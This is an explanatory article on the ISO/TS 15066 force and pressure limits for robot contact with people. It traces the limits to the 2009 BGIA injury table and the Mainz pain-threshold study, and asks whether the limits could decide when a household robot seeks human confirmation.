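# ISO/TS 15066 force and pressure limits for robot contact with people, and their use in deciding when a robot should ask first

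## What the limits cover and why they might decide when a robot asks

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2016), the international federation of national standards bodies, published it in February 2016 to supplement its general safety standards for industrial robots. Its best-known part is an annex that lists how much force and pressure a robot may apply to each region of the body when it touches or traps a person.

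Manufacturers have traditionally kept people out of a robot's working area while it runs. This protects workers, but it rules out jobs that need both a machine's strength and endurance and a person's skill at handling things that are slightly out of place. Letting people work beside a running robot requires limits on how hard it may bump into them, which ISO/TS 15066 provides.

### Working without a fence

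A collaborative application is a robot task in which people may be within the robot's reach while it moves. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, counts a task as collaborative if the operator and the robot share a safeguarded space during even one part of the robot's sequence. EU-OSHA reports that in most current installations, people and robots work side by side on separate jobs or take turns, rather than working as a team.

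The word "collaborative" describes the application, not the robot. ISO (2025) avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-2, which now includes most of the specification, because only a complete application, including its tool, workpiece and program, can be judged collaborative or not. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether an application is still acceptable if a weak, force-limited robot is handling a knife.

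Designers can protect people in such an application with speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a gap between the person and the robot. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar track the person, and the controller calculates the minimum gap using the speeds of the person and the robot, the braking time and the sensor error. If the person comes closer than that, the robot stops before it can touch them. The two can move around in the same space, but they cannot work closely together.

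Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch the person, provided that force and pressure stay under set limits. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual chapter from the US workplace safety regulator, describes two ways to achieve this. The robot can be so light or slow that it has little energy to transfer, or it can use torque sensors in its joints to detect resistance and safety logic to slow or stop the arm. These controls usually stop the arm only after contact, because the contact triggers the stop.

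According to OSHA, force-limited applications usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than the robot is capable of. Many installations therefore combine force limiting with monitoring of how close people are, so that the robot moves fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when somebody approaches.

A robot has to come close to a person to hand them a cup or help them out of a chair, so the force and pressure limits are the natural source of guidance for such work.

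### Why one push needs two measures

The force limit caps the total push on a body region, in newtons (N). The pressure limit caps the local force per unit area, in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). Average pressure is force divided by contact area, so a push that is harmless over a large area can be harmful over a small one.

Suppose a robot pushes with 60 N, about the weight of a six-kilogram bag of potatoes. If it pushes with an open palm that has 60 cm² of contact, the average pressure is 1 N/cm², and the contact is a firm shove. If it pushes with the tip of a flat screwdriver, 6 mm wide and 1 mm thick, the area shrinks to 0.06 cm², the average pressure rises to 1,000 N/cm², and the tip digs into the skin. These averages understate the difference, because the corners of the tip concentrate the load and the pressure limit applies to the highest local value.

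A pressure limit alone would not be enough, because a thickly padded robot arm can spread its push so widely that the pressure stays low. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives two reasons for limiting force as well, which are that a soft but heavy push can still overload deeper tissue and that it can knock a person over. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, says in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and force limits for large contact areas such as the robot's arm.

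An application has to meet both limits, and DGUV treats a breach of either as a failure. The usual first remedy is to lower the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the designer has to change the hardware by adding larger surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper. This is manageable in a factory cell, where the engineers know which tool the robot carries and can round off its edges in advance. But a robot that picks up whatever is on a table has a new contact surface with every object.

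### Trapped or bumped

How long the load lasts and whether the person can get away from it matter as much as its size, so the specification distinguishes two kinds of contact.

In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part or presses on it for a sustained time. ISO defines it as contact in which the body part can be clamped between a moving part of the robot and something else in the cell, fixed or moving. The standard example is a hand caught between a gripper and a tabletop. In transient contact, the body part is free to recoil, as when a swinging robot arm knocks someone's shoulder back. Nelson Shea compares quasi-static contact to squeezing, which can seriously damage a trapped hand, and transient contact to a bump or knock, which a person can withstand much more of.

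Whether contact is transient or quasi-static depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. If a robot pushes against the upper body of a person who can step back, the contact is transient. If a wall is behind the person, the same motion at the same speed pins them, and the contact is quasi-static. This is one reason OSHA wants a separate risk assessment for every installation, even where the equipment is identical.

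When a robot clamps a hand, the force may spike at first impact and then settle to a steady squeeze. DGUV has testers judge the spike against the limits for short loads and the steady force against the limits for clamping. In most applications DGUV considers, clamping of the hands and lower arms determines how engineers design the cell and set the robot's safety parameters, and the critical value is usually the pressure at the edges of tools and workpieces. DGUV also requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

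### Pain as the dividing line

Setting a force limit requires choosing which effect on the body it should prevent. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* assumes that nobody can rule out a collision when people and robots share their work, so the strain from a collision has to stay low and tolerable. It names two possible thresholds, the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise) and the onset of pain (the load at which a rising feeling of pressure first becomes painful).

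ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on the onset of pain, and Nelson Shea calls its values conservative. Pain onset is more practical to measure than injury because researchers can raise the load on a volunteer until it begins to hurt and then stop, whereas measuring injury thresholds would mean deliberately injuring people.

Pain onset is still an awkward basis for a standard. No instrument measures it directly, so volunteers press a button when the pressure becomes painful. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* acknowledges that the threshold varies from person to person, and in the same person from one occasion to another. Any single limit is therefore a chosen value within a range of reported thresholds, and a contact just under it can still hurt a sensitive person.

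### When should a robot ask?

In a factory, engineers decide whether contact is acceptable before the robot starts work, instead of asking the worker for permission each time the arm moves. OSHA's procedure has them list which parts of the body the robot might touch and whether each contact would be transient or quasi-static, measure the force and pressure, and compare the results with the limits. If the measurements exceed the limits, they change the application.

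This procedure does not fit general-purpose robots well. These robots, often humanoids, carry out varied instructions in places not engineered for them, usually under the control of a learned model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a set of Google DeepMind models that can control a whole humanoid. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and places it in the bin. The stated aim is for robots to do useful work in homes and workplaces. No engineer can list in advance every contact such a robot will have with people, because its task may not be known until somebody requests it.

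Many learned robot control systems have a natural place for a check because they split the work between a slower part that plans and a faster part that moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the example of π0.5, which first predicts a subtask in ordinary language, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes the same division in another model, where the upper level chooses the subtask and the lower level determines how to carry it out. Each subtask is a step in the robot's plan that a person or a program can review before the robot carries it out. However, the wording of a step does not fix the force. "Close the drawer" can end in a gentle push or a slam, so anyone judging the step by its force has to predict what the lower level will do.

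Confirmation means a person's explicit approval of a step before the robot begins it. A robot cannot ask for confirmation of everything it does. Parada reports tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a five-minute task involved 200 decisions and the robot asked about each one, the person would face a question every 1.5 seconds and would find it easier to do the task themselves. But never asking is also unacceptable, at least for steps that could hurt someone.

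Google DeepMind already tests whether its planning model asks for human help when it is uncertain, and the model can stop the robot safely if somebody comes too close. Neither trigger fully covers a robot that has to apply force near a person. A robot can be certain about its task and still press too hard, and a rule based on closeness alone would interrupt every handover, because a handover requires the robot to be close to a person.

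A published force or pressure limit might be a better way to decide which steps a robot should confirm with a person first. Such limits come from tests on people and differ by body region, and an outsider can check whether a robot stays within them. Under the simplest rule, the robot would estimate the force or pressure of the contact a step could cause, go ahead if the estimate is under the limits, and otherwise ask.

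ISO wrote the specification to protect industrial workers, mainly from injury through unintended contact with a robot. Using the same limits to decide when a robot needs approval would apply them to a general-purpose robot's deliberate actions near anyone who happens to be there.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) points out that power and force limiting covers intentional as well as incidental contact. But the surrounding guidance treats touch as something to avoid where possible, and DGUV tells designers to keep contact to a minimum. A robot that helps people at home will sometimes have to touch them to be of any use. In 2016, ISO excluded non-industrial robots from the specification's scope, but added that its safety principles could be useful in other areas of robotics.

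Whether the limits can do this second job depends on the step. Imagine a general-purpose robot in a kitchen with a person seated at the table. In the course of a morning it might come to any of these four steps:

- **Closing the drawer.** The robot pushes a drawer shut while the person's hand is near the opening.
- **Carrying the box.** The robot carries a box past the person's chest on its way to the other side of the room.
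- **Handing over the tea.** The robot holds out a mug of hot tea, and the person reaches for it.
- **Steadying the elbow.** The person gets up from the chair, and the robot holds their elbow to steady them as they rise.

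## Where the numbers came from: the accident insurers' table and the Mainz pain study, 2009 to 2014

A robot that asks for confirmation whenever a step might exceed a force or pressure limit protects people only as well as the limit does. The figures behind ISO/TS 15066 come from two German projects, one concerned with preventing injury and the other with preventing pain. In 2009 the accident insurers drew up a table from older literature, with limits meant to rule out anything worse than a minor injury. Between 2011 and 2014, doctors and psychologists at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 volunteers to find the load at which pressure starts to hurt.

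### Fifteen body regions and four numbers

By the late 2000s, the standards for industrial robots allowed people and robots to share a workspace, and a company setting one up had to assess how badly a collision might injure someone. Ottersbach and Umbreit, in *Research on Biomechanic Stress Factors of Workplaces with Collaborating Robots*, report that the standards contained too few requirements for this assessment. A company that measured how hard its robot pushed had nothing to compare the result with.

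The accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, BGIA (later renamed IFA), published recommendations in 2009 (BGIA 2009) and revised them in February 2011. It divided the body's surface into 15 regions and gave each region four numbers. Three are limits: a clamping force for quasi-static contact, an impact force for transient contact, and a pressure. The fourth, the compression constant, is a stiffness, the force in newtons needed to press the region in by one millimetre.

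| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Compression constant (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| Front of the neck | 35 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Chest | 140 | 210 | 45 | 25 |
| Belly | 110 | 160 | 35 | 10 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190 | 50 | 30 |
| Hand and fingers | 135 | 180 | 60 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 250 | 80 | 50 |

In 14 of the 15 regions, the impact limit is 14 to 50 percent higher than the clamping limit. For the front of the neck, BGIA set the two limits equal.

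According to Ottersbach and Umbreit, the institute arrived at these values by collecting injury data from publications and databases, deriving guiding limits for each region, and checking some of them in the laboratory. Schmidt's Mainz doctoral thesis, *Druckschmerzschwellenmessung* (2016), says that the limits were based on literature searches and expert opinion, and that there was no official accident data on collaborative robots that could be analysed statistically.

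The published research was also thin. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, had the Fraunhofer IFF research institute search for usable results published since 1945. The researchers assessed 1,036 papers and found 37 that helped with judging the mechanical risks of collaborative robots. BGIA's limits for the side of the neck and the chest differ by 5 N, which suggests more precision than the evidence supported. BGIA called its limits "orientation values" and expected later research to change them.

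### A worked example for the hand

BGIA explains how the force and pressure limits work together with the example of a robot clamping a hand. It assumes a force limit of 135 N and a pressure limit of 50 N/cm². If the pressure is even across the contact area A, in square centimetres, the largest permissible force is whichever is smaller:

F = 135 N or F = 50 N/cm² × A

The two limits allow the same force when the contact area A is 135 ÷ 50 = 2.7 cm². On a smaller area the pressure limit is stricter. If the edge of a closing drawer catches a finger over 0.5 cm², the robot may push with only 25 N. On a larger area the force limit is stricter, so a flat panel that touches 5.4 cm² of the hand may push with at most 135 N, although the pressure is then only 25 N/cm². The 50 N/cm² is assumed for this example. With the 60 N/cm² that BGIA's table gives for the hand, the two limits meet at 2.25 cm².

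BGIA treats each body region as a simple spring, so dividing the force limit by the region's stiffness, called the compression constant, gives the depth at which the force reaches that limit. A clamped hand reaches its limit of 135 N at 135 N ÷ 75 N/mm = 1.8 mm. The belly is much softer and reaches its limit of 110 N only at 11 mm, which gives a robot about six times as much distance to stop.

BGIA applies all of this to an imaginary assembly bench. A robot plugs components into a console while a worker reaches through a window and holds the loose cables out of the way. The worker's hands and arms are 8 to 43 cm from the robot. In 100 trial runs, the force on the robot at each point of its path stays within 8 N of the expected value, so the controller treats any larger deviation as a collision and reverses the arm.

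The robot could hit the hand, the lower arm or the upper arm, so BGIA takes the strictest values from the three regions, which are an impact force of 180 N, a pressure of 50 N/cm² and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The arm must stop before it presses 180 ÷ 75 = 2.4 mm into the worker. At that stiffness the force passes 8 N after about 0.1 mm, which leaves about 2.3 mm for braking. The contact surface must measure at least 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 cm², and the example gripper meets this requirement with blunt jaws of 4.8 cm².

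The method works only for tasks that repeat. The 8 N threshold comes from running an identical job 100 times, and a general-purpose robot that clears a particular table once has no such record of the forces to expect.

### What the 2009 limits left out

BGIA attached conditions to its table, and most of them fail in a home.

BGIA wrote the limits for unintended collisions. It expressly excluded deliberate contact that is essential to the task, and it did not promise that the limits would adequately protect anyone who misuses the system or provokes a collision on purpose. A robot that steadies a person's elbow as they stand up touches them deliberately, so BGIA's 150 N limit for the upper arm and elbow was not meant to guide how firmly the robot may hold on.

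BGIA's recommendations required the people working with the robot to be healthy and qualified for the work. A company doctor was to confirm this, using at least the standard of the medical examination for driving, controlling and monitoring jobs, and signs were to keep everyone else out. BGIA thought the recommendations could also be useful for service robots, although people who use those robots seldom have a company doctor.

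BGIA ruled out sharp, pointed, shearing or cutting edges and rough surfaces wherever a collision might happen, and required the contact area to be at least 5 mm across. Eyes, ears, nose and mouth needed separate protection, such as goggles, so the 65 N limit for the face does not cover a finger-sized gripper hitting the eye. BGIA also ruled out additional non-mechanical loads, such as radiation or electric current, so a robot carrying a mug of hot tea would break that condition however gently it moved.

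BGIA accepted some harm within its 2009 limits. A collision could strain the skin and the tissue beneath it, but it was not to cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other damage to the skeleton. No injury was to exceed grade 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank injuries by severity. A contact within the limits could therefore hurt and leave a bruise. BGIA also mentions that a collision might interrupt the person's work and require medical treatment.

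### Pressing until it hurts

The insurers wanted better evidence, and they chose to measure pain. DGUV's *Development of an algometer test facility for research projects* describes a planned map of pain thresholds across the body, which researchers could use to check the limits in the 2009 recommendations. DGUV funded the University of Mainz to make the map as project FP 317. In the project's final report, *Kollaborierende Roboter*, Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) say that their earlier review had found no systematic, standardized measurements of pressure pain across the human body.

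The Mainz researchers used an algometer, a device that presses on the body with a known force. Doctors often hold one by hand, which makes the force rise unevenly. Melia, Schmidt, Geissler and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring mechanical pain*, tested an automatic version on ten volunteers, with supports that held the body in place. The probe was a square plunger, 14 mm on each side, with rounded edges and corners. It met the skin at a right angle, and its force rose by 5 N per second, or 2 N per second at the temple, chewing muscle and neck muscle, which the researchers considered more sensitive or medically riskier. The volunteer pressed a button at the first noticeable pain, and the plunger withdrew.

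Pressure under the plunger was harder to measure than force. The team first laid a film under a round plunger, but it wrinkled, and volunteers felt the folds as something sharp and pressed the button too early. The team switched to the square plunger and glued on a purpose-made film with 184 sensor cells of about 1 mm² each. This film could not cover the corners, where pressure tends to be highest, so the team extrapolated the corner values from the neighboring cells.

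The Mainz researchers and the German standards committee for robots chose 29 points on the body. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes. Each volunteer went through three rounds, usually over two days, for a total of 87 measurements for a man and 84 for a woman.

With the force rising by 5 N per second, a typical fingertip measurement takes about 12 seconds. That resembles a slow squeeze, so the Mainz data are relevant to clamping. They include no short impacts, and no clamping by soft objects, which the team hoped to study later.

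The main study had 100 volunteers, 57 men and 43 women, aged 18 to 66 with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metal companies, and the others were students and staff of the university and people they knew. The researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant, had diabetes, brittle bones, a skin disease or chronic pain, or took painkillers or blood thinners. Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain. Muttray and colleagues argue that this has little effect on the results, since people who work beside robots are probably also less worried about a light squeeze. That argument is reasonable for a factory, but it doesn't apply to a frail person at home, who might have failed the medical screening or refused to take part.

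### What the volunteers reported

The table gives results for five of the 29 points. Half the volunteers reported pain at or below the median, one in ten at or below the 10th percentile, and nine in ten at or below the 90th. The pressure figures are peaks, the highest local values under the plunger.

| Point on the body | Force at first pain (N), median | 10th to 90th percentile | Peak pressure at first pain (N/cm²), median | 10th to 90th percentile |
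|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 | 9 to 26 | 66 | 34 to 182 |
| Breastbone | 35 | 21 to 58 | 95 | 44 to 165 |
| Back of the hand* | 44 | 26 to 69 | 141 | 74 to 279 |
| Index fingertip* | 58 | 35 to 102 | 185 | 84 to 341 |
| Thigh muscle | 52 | 23 to 110 | 125 | 67 to 404 |

*Non-dominant hand.

DGUV's summary of the project, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, uses the chewing muscle and the fingertip to show how much the thresholds vary. It takes almost four times as much force to cause pain at the fingertip as at the chewing muscle. At each point, volunteers near the top of the range withstood nearly three times as much force as those near the bottom.

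Most of that spread reflects real differences between people. When a second examiner repeated the tests on 20 of the volunteers about a week later, differences between people accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their average force thresholds. For peak pressure the figure was 82 percent, but it could be far lower at single points. It was 32 percent at the breastbone, where most of the variation was between sessions. Muttray and colleagues consider the pressure data good enough for setting limits for a group but not for judging an individual. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, a later paper on the same volunteers, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues advise caution with the peak pressures at the breastbone, forehead, abdomen and spine. The uncertainty at the breastbone matters for a robot that carries a box past someone's chest, because the team measured only one other point on the chest, the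 chest muscle, and only in men.

Women reported pain at about a quarter less force than men. The gap was widest at the deltoid muscle of the shoulder, where women averaged 27 N and men 46 N, and it almost disappeared on the back of the hand. Metal workers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers at nearly every point, but the difference was statistically significant at only a few, mostly on the hands. At the end joint of the non-dominant index finger, metal workers averaged 50 N and the others 39 N. Metal workers may have higher thresholds because people who are sensitive to pain avoid the work, because years of knocks change how workers judge pain, or partly because their skin is callused. Age made little difference within the range tested.

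These effects influence any limit derived from the whole group. Men made up 57 percent of the volunteers and metal workers 40 percent, and both groups had higher thresholds. A sample of people who live with a household robot would probably have included more women and far fewer metal workers, so its thresholds would have been lower. Muttray and colleagues left the ISO committee to decide whether the limits should account for sex and occupation.

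### Why the peak matters more than the average

The plunger covered about 1.9 cm², so the median fingertip force of 58 N gives an average pressure of about 30 N/cm². The median peak pressure was 185 N/cm², six times as high. At the chewing muscle, the peak was about eight times the average.

Geissler and colleagues wanted to know whether pressure peaks, rather than the total force, trigger pain. The pressure over bone was uneven, with pronounced peaks where the bone resisted the plunger. The pressure over muscle was concentrated around the plunger's corners, because soft tissue stretches over the flat surface as the plunger sinks in. Muttray and colleagues add that some volunteers could point to the spot that hurt, which was where the film recorded the highest pressure. This does not prove that peaks alone cause the pain, and Geissler and colleagues conclude only that they could be relevant.

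Robot designers therefore have less reason to trust the shortcut in BGIA's hand example, which divides the force by the contact area. That gives the right pressure only if the load is even, and the load under a flat plunger with rounded edges was far from even. A gripper with exactly 2.7 cm² of contact would probably exceed 50 N/cm² somewhere along its edge. BGIA described the calculation as a rough guide and asked for measurements wherever possible. Some companies acted on the early Mainz results, replacing angular tools with rounded ones before the project had finished.

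The peaks also make it harder to compare the Mainz results with the 2009 table. BGIA's force limits look high beside the pain data. BGIA allowed 65 N of clamping on the face, whereas the highest threshold of any volunteer at the chewing muscle was 50 N. It allowed 140 N on the chest, where the highest threshold, measured at the breastbone, was 133 N. But its pressure limits look low. The limits of 20 N/cm² for the face and 60 N/cm² for the hand are below the peak pressures at which even the most sensitive tenth of volunteers reported pain at the chewing muscle and the fingertip.

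Both impressions depend on the size of the probe. Pain begins at a lower force when the contact is small, so the Mainz force values would be too strict for a broad, padded robot arm. With a 1.9 cm² plunger, a push on the face would have reached BGIA's pressure limit at 38 N even if the load were spread uniformly, well below the force limit of 65 N. The 2009 limits were therefore strict for small, hard objects and generous for large surfaces, and the Mainz study tested only a small, hard object.

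### Bruises below the pain threshold

The researchers inspected the skin after every measurement because little was known about whether a load at the pain threshold can cause visible damage. In 12,047 measurements they found 16 bruises (haematomas), most of them one or two centimetres across. These occurred in ten people, mostly women, and only at the pelvis, thigh and calf. There were also 12 slight abrasions and 173 cases of reddening, which usually faded within minutes. Everyone healed completely, but the team removed one woman from the study after she developed two bruises on the first day.

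The bruises and abrasions appeared only after a spot had been pressed at least twice, and Muttray and colleagues attribute them to the cumulative effect of repeated pressing. They conclude that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people. They reason that a robot in a factory is unlikely to trap the same part of the body twice in quick succession, because the company has to investigate the first event.

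That reasoning does not apply to a robot that helps the same person out of the same chair several times a day and grips them in the same place. The conclusion also does not cover people whose blood clots poorly, because the study excluded them. Many older people take blood thinners, and the Mainz data cannot show how repeated squeezes at the pain threshold would affect them.

### The argument about using pain

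Data on pain doesn't settle whether pain belongs in a safety standard. In its study for KAN, Fraunhofer proposed that it should. Machinery standards already used two grades of injury, S1 and S2, and Fraunhofer suggested adding two milder ones. S0 would cover small bruises and swellings that heal fully without treatment and leave the skin unbroken. H, for "harmless", would cover contact that causes no pain, so the onset of pain would separate H from S0.

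KAN disagreed with its own contractor on this point, holding that a standard should define grades of injury by mechanical load, which is the cause, rather than by pain, which is an effect. The Mainz data show that the objection is serious. If pain defined injury, the same 58 N squeeze on the fingertip would be harmless for half of the volunteers and a minor injury for the other half. An engineer who can measure the force still cannot know how sensitive the next worker will be.

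Pain also depends on more than the load. Schmidt notes that it has emotional and cognitive sides as well as a sensory one, which makes it difficult to measure. Muttray and colleagues similarly caution that their own results, though expressed in physical units, represent human sensations.

The objection is weaker against limits than against grades. A limit in N/cm² specifies a load, as KAN wanted, even if the evidence for it comes from people pressing a button. In its summary of the study, KAN also accepts that finding the thresholds requires research into pain. Even under KAN's proposal, someone has to choose how many people a permitted load may hurt.

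The best argument for basing the limits on pain is that researchers can test it without injuring anyone. The ethics committee of the regional medical association approved the Mainz study, and the volunteers gave written consent. No accident statistics were available to use in place of an experiment.

Relying on pain assumes that it begins before injury does. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state that their own experiment rests on this assumption. The Mainz results support it for a single slow press on a healthy adult, but less so for repeated presses. The assumption fails for people who feel little pain, for instance because diabetes has damaged their nerves. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) add that how well pain indicates a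 risk of injury varies with the contact surface, the part of the body and the depth of the tissue.

### What the 75th percentile means

Muttray and colleagues supplied the percentiles and said that choosing limits from them was the ISO committee's job. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) notes that specific pressure values from the distribution went into the standards documents. ISO's 2016 pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the Mainz peak pressures.

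A limit at the 75th percentile is the peak pressure by which 75 percent of the volunteers had pressed the button to report pain, not a pressure that 75 percent could bear without pain. At the index fingertip of the non-dominant hand, it is 273 N/cm². Women's thresholds were lower at most points, so the share of women who had reported pain by that pressure was probably higher than 75 percent.

The committee could have spared nearly everyone pain by choosing a low percentile. At the 10th percentile, the fingertip limit would have been 84 N/cm², less than a third of the limit it adopted, and robots would have had to move more slowly or carry much more padding.

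One argument for the higher value is that the volunteers reported the first trace of pain, which is well below what people can bear. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, a later experiment on 40 men, the force at the limit of bearable pain was roughly four times the force at onset. IFA describes contact at this level as an unpleasant event, not an injury. Such contact should also be rare in a factory. A worker who very occasionally gets a brief, slightly painful squeeze, with no lasting harm, has arguably received the protection a safety standard should provide.

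The evidence that such a squeeze is harmless has a gap, though. Each volunteer in the Mainz study stopped the plunger when it began to hurt, so the team found only that people were safe at their own pain thresholds. A limit at the 75th percentile of the group exposes sensitive people to much more pressure. Someone at the 10th percentile for the fingertip feels pain at 84 N/cm², and the limit would let a robot press more than three times as hard, a load the study never applied to anyone that sensitive.

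The list of bruises in the final report is a further reason for care. In 10 of the 16 cases, every peak pressure the team had recorded at that spot up to the time of the bruise was below the group's 75th percentile. These people had thresholds well under the eventual limit, and two or more presses at their own threshold were enough to bruise them. A single press at the limit may well be harmless to them too, but the study cannot show that.

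The move from an injury criterion to a pain criterion made the pressure values less strict. BGIA had allowed up to 20 N/cm² anywhere on the face to prevent more than minor injury, whereas the 75th percentile for the onset of pain at the chewing muscle is 110 N/cm². This is probably because the two figures describe different quantities. Muttray and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly reported forces, or pressures averaged over the whole probe, while their film measured peaks over about a square millimetre. If BGIA based its pressure limits on averages but applied them to peaks, the limits were stricter than its sources justified.

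The percentile matters even more if a robot uses the limit to decide when to ask. Suppose it plans to close a drawer and predicts that the edge could press on a fingertip with a peak pressure of 250 N/cm². That is below the 75th percentile, so a robot that asks only above the limit would close the drawer without asking, although well over half of the Mainz volunteers had reported pain at or below that pressure.

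## The 2016 specification: limits by body region and the speeds they allow

The ISO committee drew on both German projects for Annex A of ISO/TS 15066, which fills about a third of the 33-page document. For each of 12 body regions, the annex gives a force limit, one or more pressure limits, an effective mass and a stiffness. An engineer can use the mass and stiffness to convert the force limit into a speed limit. A speed limit is useful because a robot can control its speed before it touches anyone, but can measure the contact force only once contact has begun.

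The annex is "informative", which in ISO documents means it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) also says that readers should expect the values to change in future editions. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on later pain experiments, explains that the committee had no complete set of verified limits when it published the specification, so most of the values were provisional.

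### The limits for each region

DGUV reproduces the annex's forces, pressures and multipliers. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the annex's forces, masses and stiffness values. The force limits in the two sources agree for all 12 body regions.

| Body region | Force limit, quasi-static (N) | Pressure limit, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Multiplier for transient contact | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
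|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 | none | 4.4 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none | 4.4 | 75 |
| Neck (sides and back) | 150 | 140 to 210 | 2 | 1.2 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160 to 210 | 2 | 40 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190 to 220 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
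| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180 to 190 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 | 2 | 0.6 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 to 250 | 2 | 75 | 50 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210 to 220 | 2 | 75 | 60 |

The pressure column has ranges because the annex sets a separate pressure limit for each of the 29 points in the Mainz study. The chest has two limits, 120 N/cm² at the breastbone and 170 N/cm² at the chest muscle. The hand has nine, from 190 N/cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand to 300 N/cm² on the dominant index fingertip. A robot can seldom determine which hand a person favors or exactly where it will touch them, so it is sensible to plan with the lowest value in the range.

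For transient contact, the engineer multiplies both limits by 2. A bump to the breastbone may therefore reach 280 N and 240 N/cm². *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of how the specification derives its limits, defines transient contact as contact lasting less than half a second. The head and face have no multiplier, because the annex permits no impacts there.

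A body part's effective mass is the mass it contributes to a collision, which can differ a lot from what the part weighs. According to Zanella and colleagues, the forearm of an average man weighs about 1.4 kg, but the annex uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the annex uses 75 kg, a whole person's weight, because the leg of a standing person cannot swing out of the way. The committee scaled its masses from data in a 1988 report on the body measurements of male military aviators, which ISO lists among its references.

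### Where each column came from

Zanella and colleagues credit the Mainz study with both the force and pressure limits in the annex, but Behrens and Pliske credit it only with the pressure limits for clamping. Comparing the annex with the accident insurers' 2009 table settles the disagreement.

| Body region | Clamping force (N), 2009 | Clamping force (N), 2016 | Pressure (N/cm²), 2009 | Pressure (N/cm²), 2016 | Impact force (N), 2009 | Impact force (N), 2016 |
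|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 20 | 110 | 90 | none allowed |
| Neck (sides and back) | 145 | 150 | 50 | 140 to 210 | 190 | 300 |
| Chest | 140 | 140 | 45 | 120 to 170 | 210 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 135 | 140 | 60 | 190 to 300 | 180 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 | 80 | 220 to 250 | 250 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 140 | 130 | 45 | 210 to 220 | 170 | 260 |

Nine of the 12 clamping forces are identical to BGIA's 2009 values, and the other three differ by 5 or 10 N. All 12 stiffness values are also identical. The main change is that the committee left out three of BGIA's 15 regions: the front of the neck, the buttocks and the feet.

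These force limits cannot come from the Mainz study, because even its most tolerant volunteer reported breastbone pain at a force below the 140 N that the annex allows on the chest.

The pressures, by contrast, are 2.3 to 5.5 times as high as BGIA's, and they match the Mainz results. *From Head to Toe*, a set of conference slides (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), lists the Mainz pressures for all 29 points, and each one equals the limit in the annex. The committee seems to have rounded to the nearest ten, since the Mainz figure of 273 N/cm² for the non-dominant fingertip became 270. The mistake in Zanella and colleagues is easy to make because the Mainz team measured force as well as pressure, and DGUV describes the project's purpose as finding limits for both.

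The two columns come from different sources and protect against different harms. According to DGUV's notes to the table, the pressure limits mark the onset of pain, while the force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and concern injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The usual description of ISO/TS 15066 as based on pain is therefore accurate only for its pressure limits. If a padded robot arm presses on someone's chest with 135 N, it is within the force limit and probably the pressure limit, but the committee had no measurements from volunteers across the whole body to show whether such a broad push hurts.

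The description of the force limits also became stricter, though the values barely changed. BGIA had said its limits would keep injuries from exceeding grade 1, which allows grade 1 injuries. DGUV describes nearly the same limits as thresholds for injuries below grade 1. DGUV considers the values conservative enough, but says this judgment rests on experience to date and that further research was in preparation.

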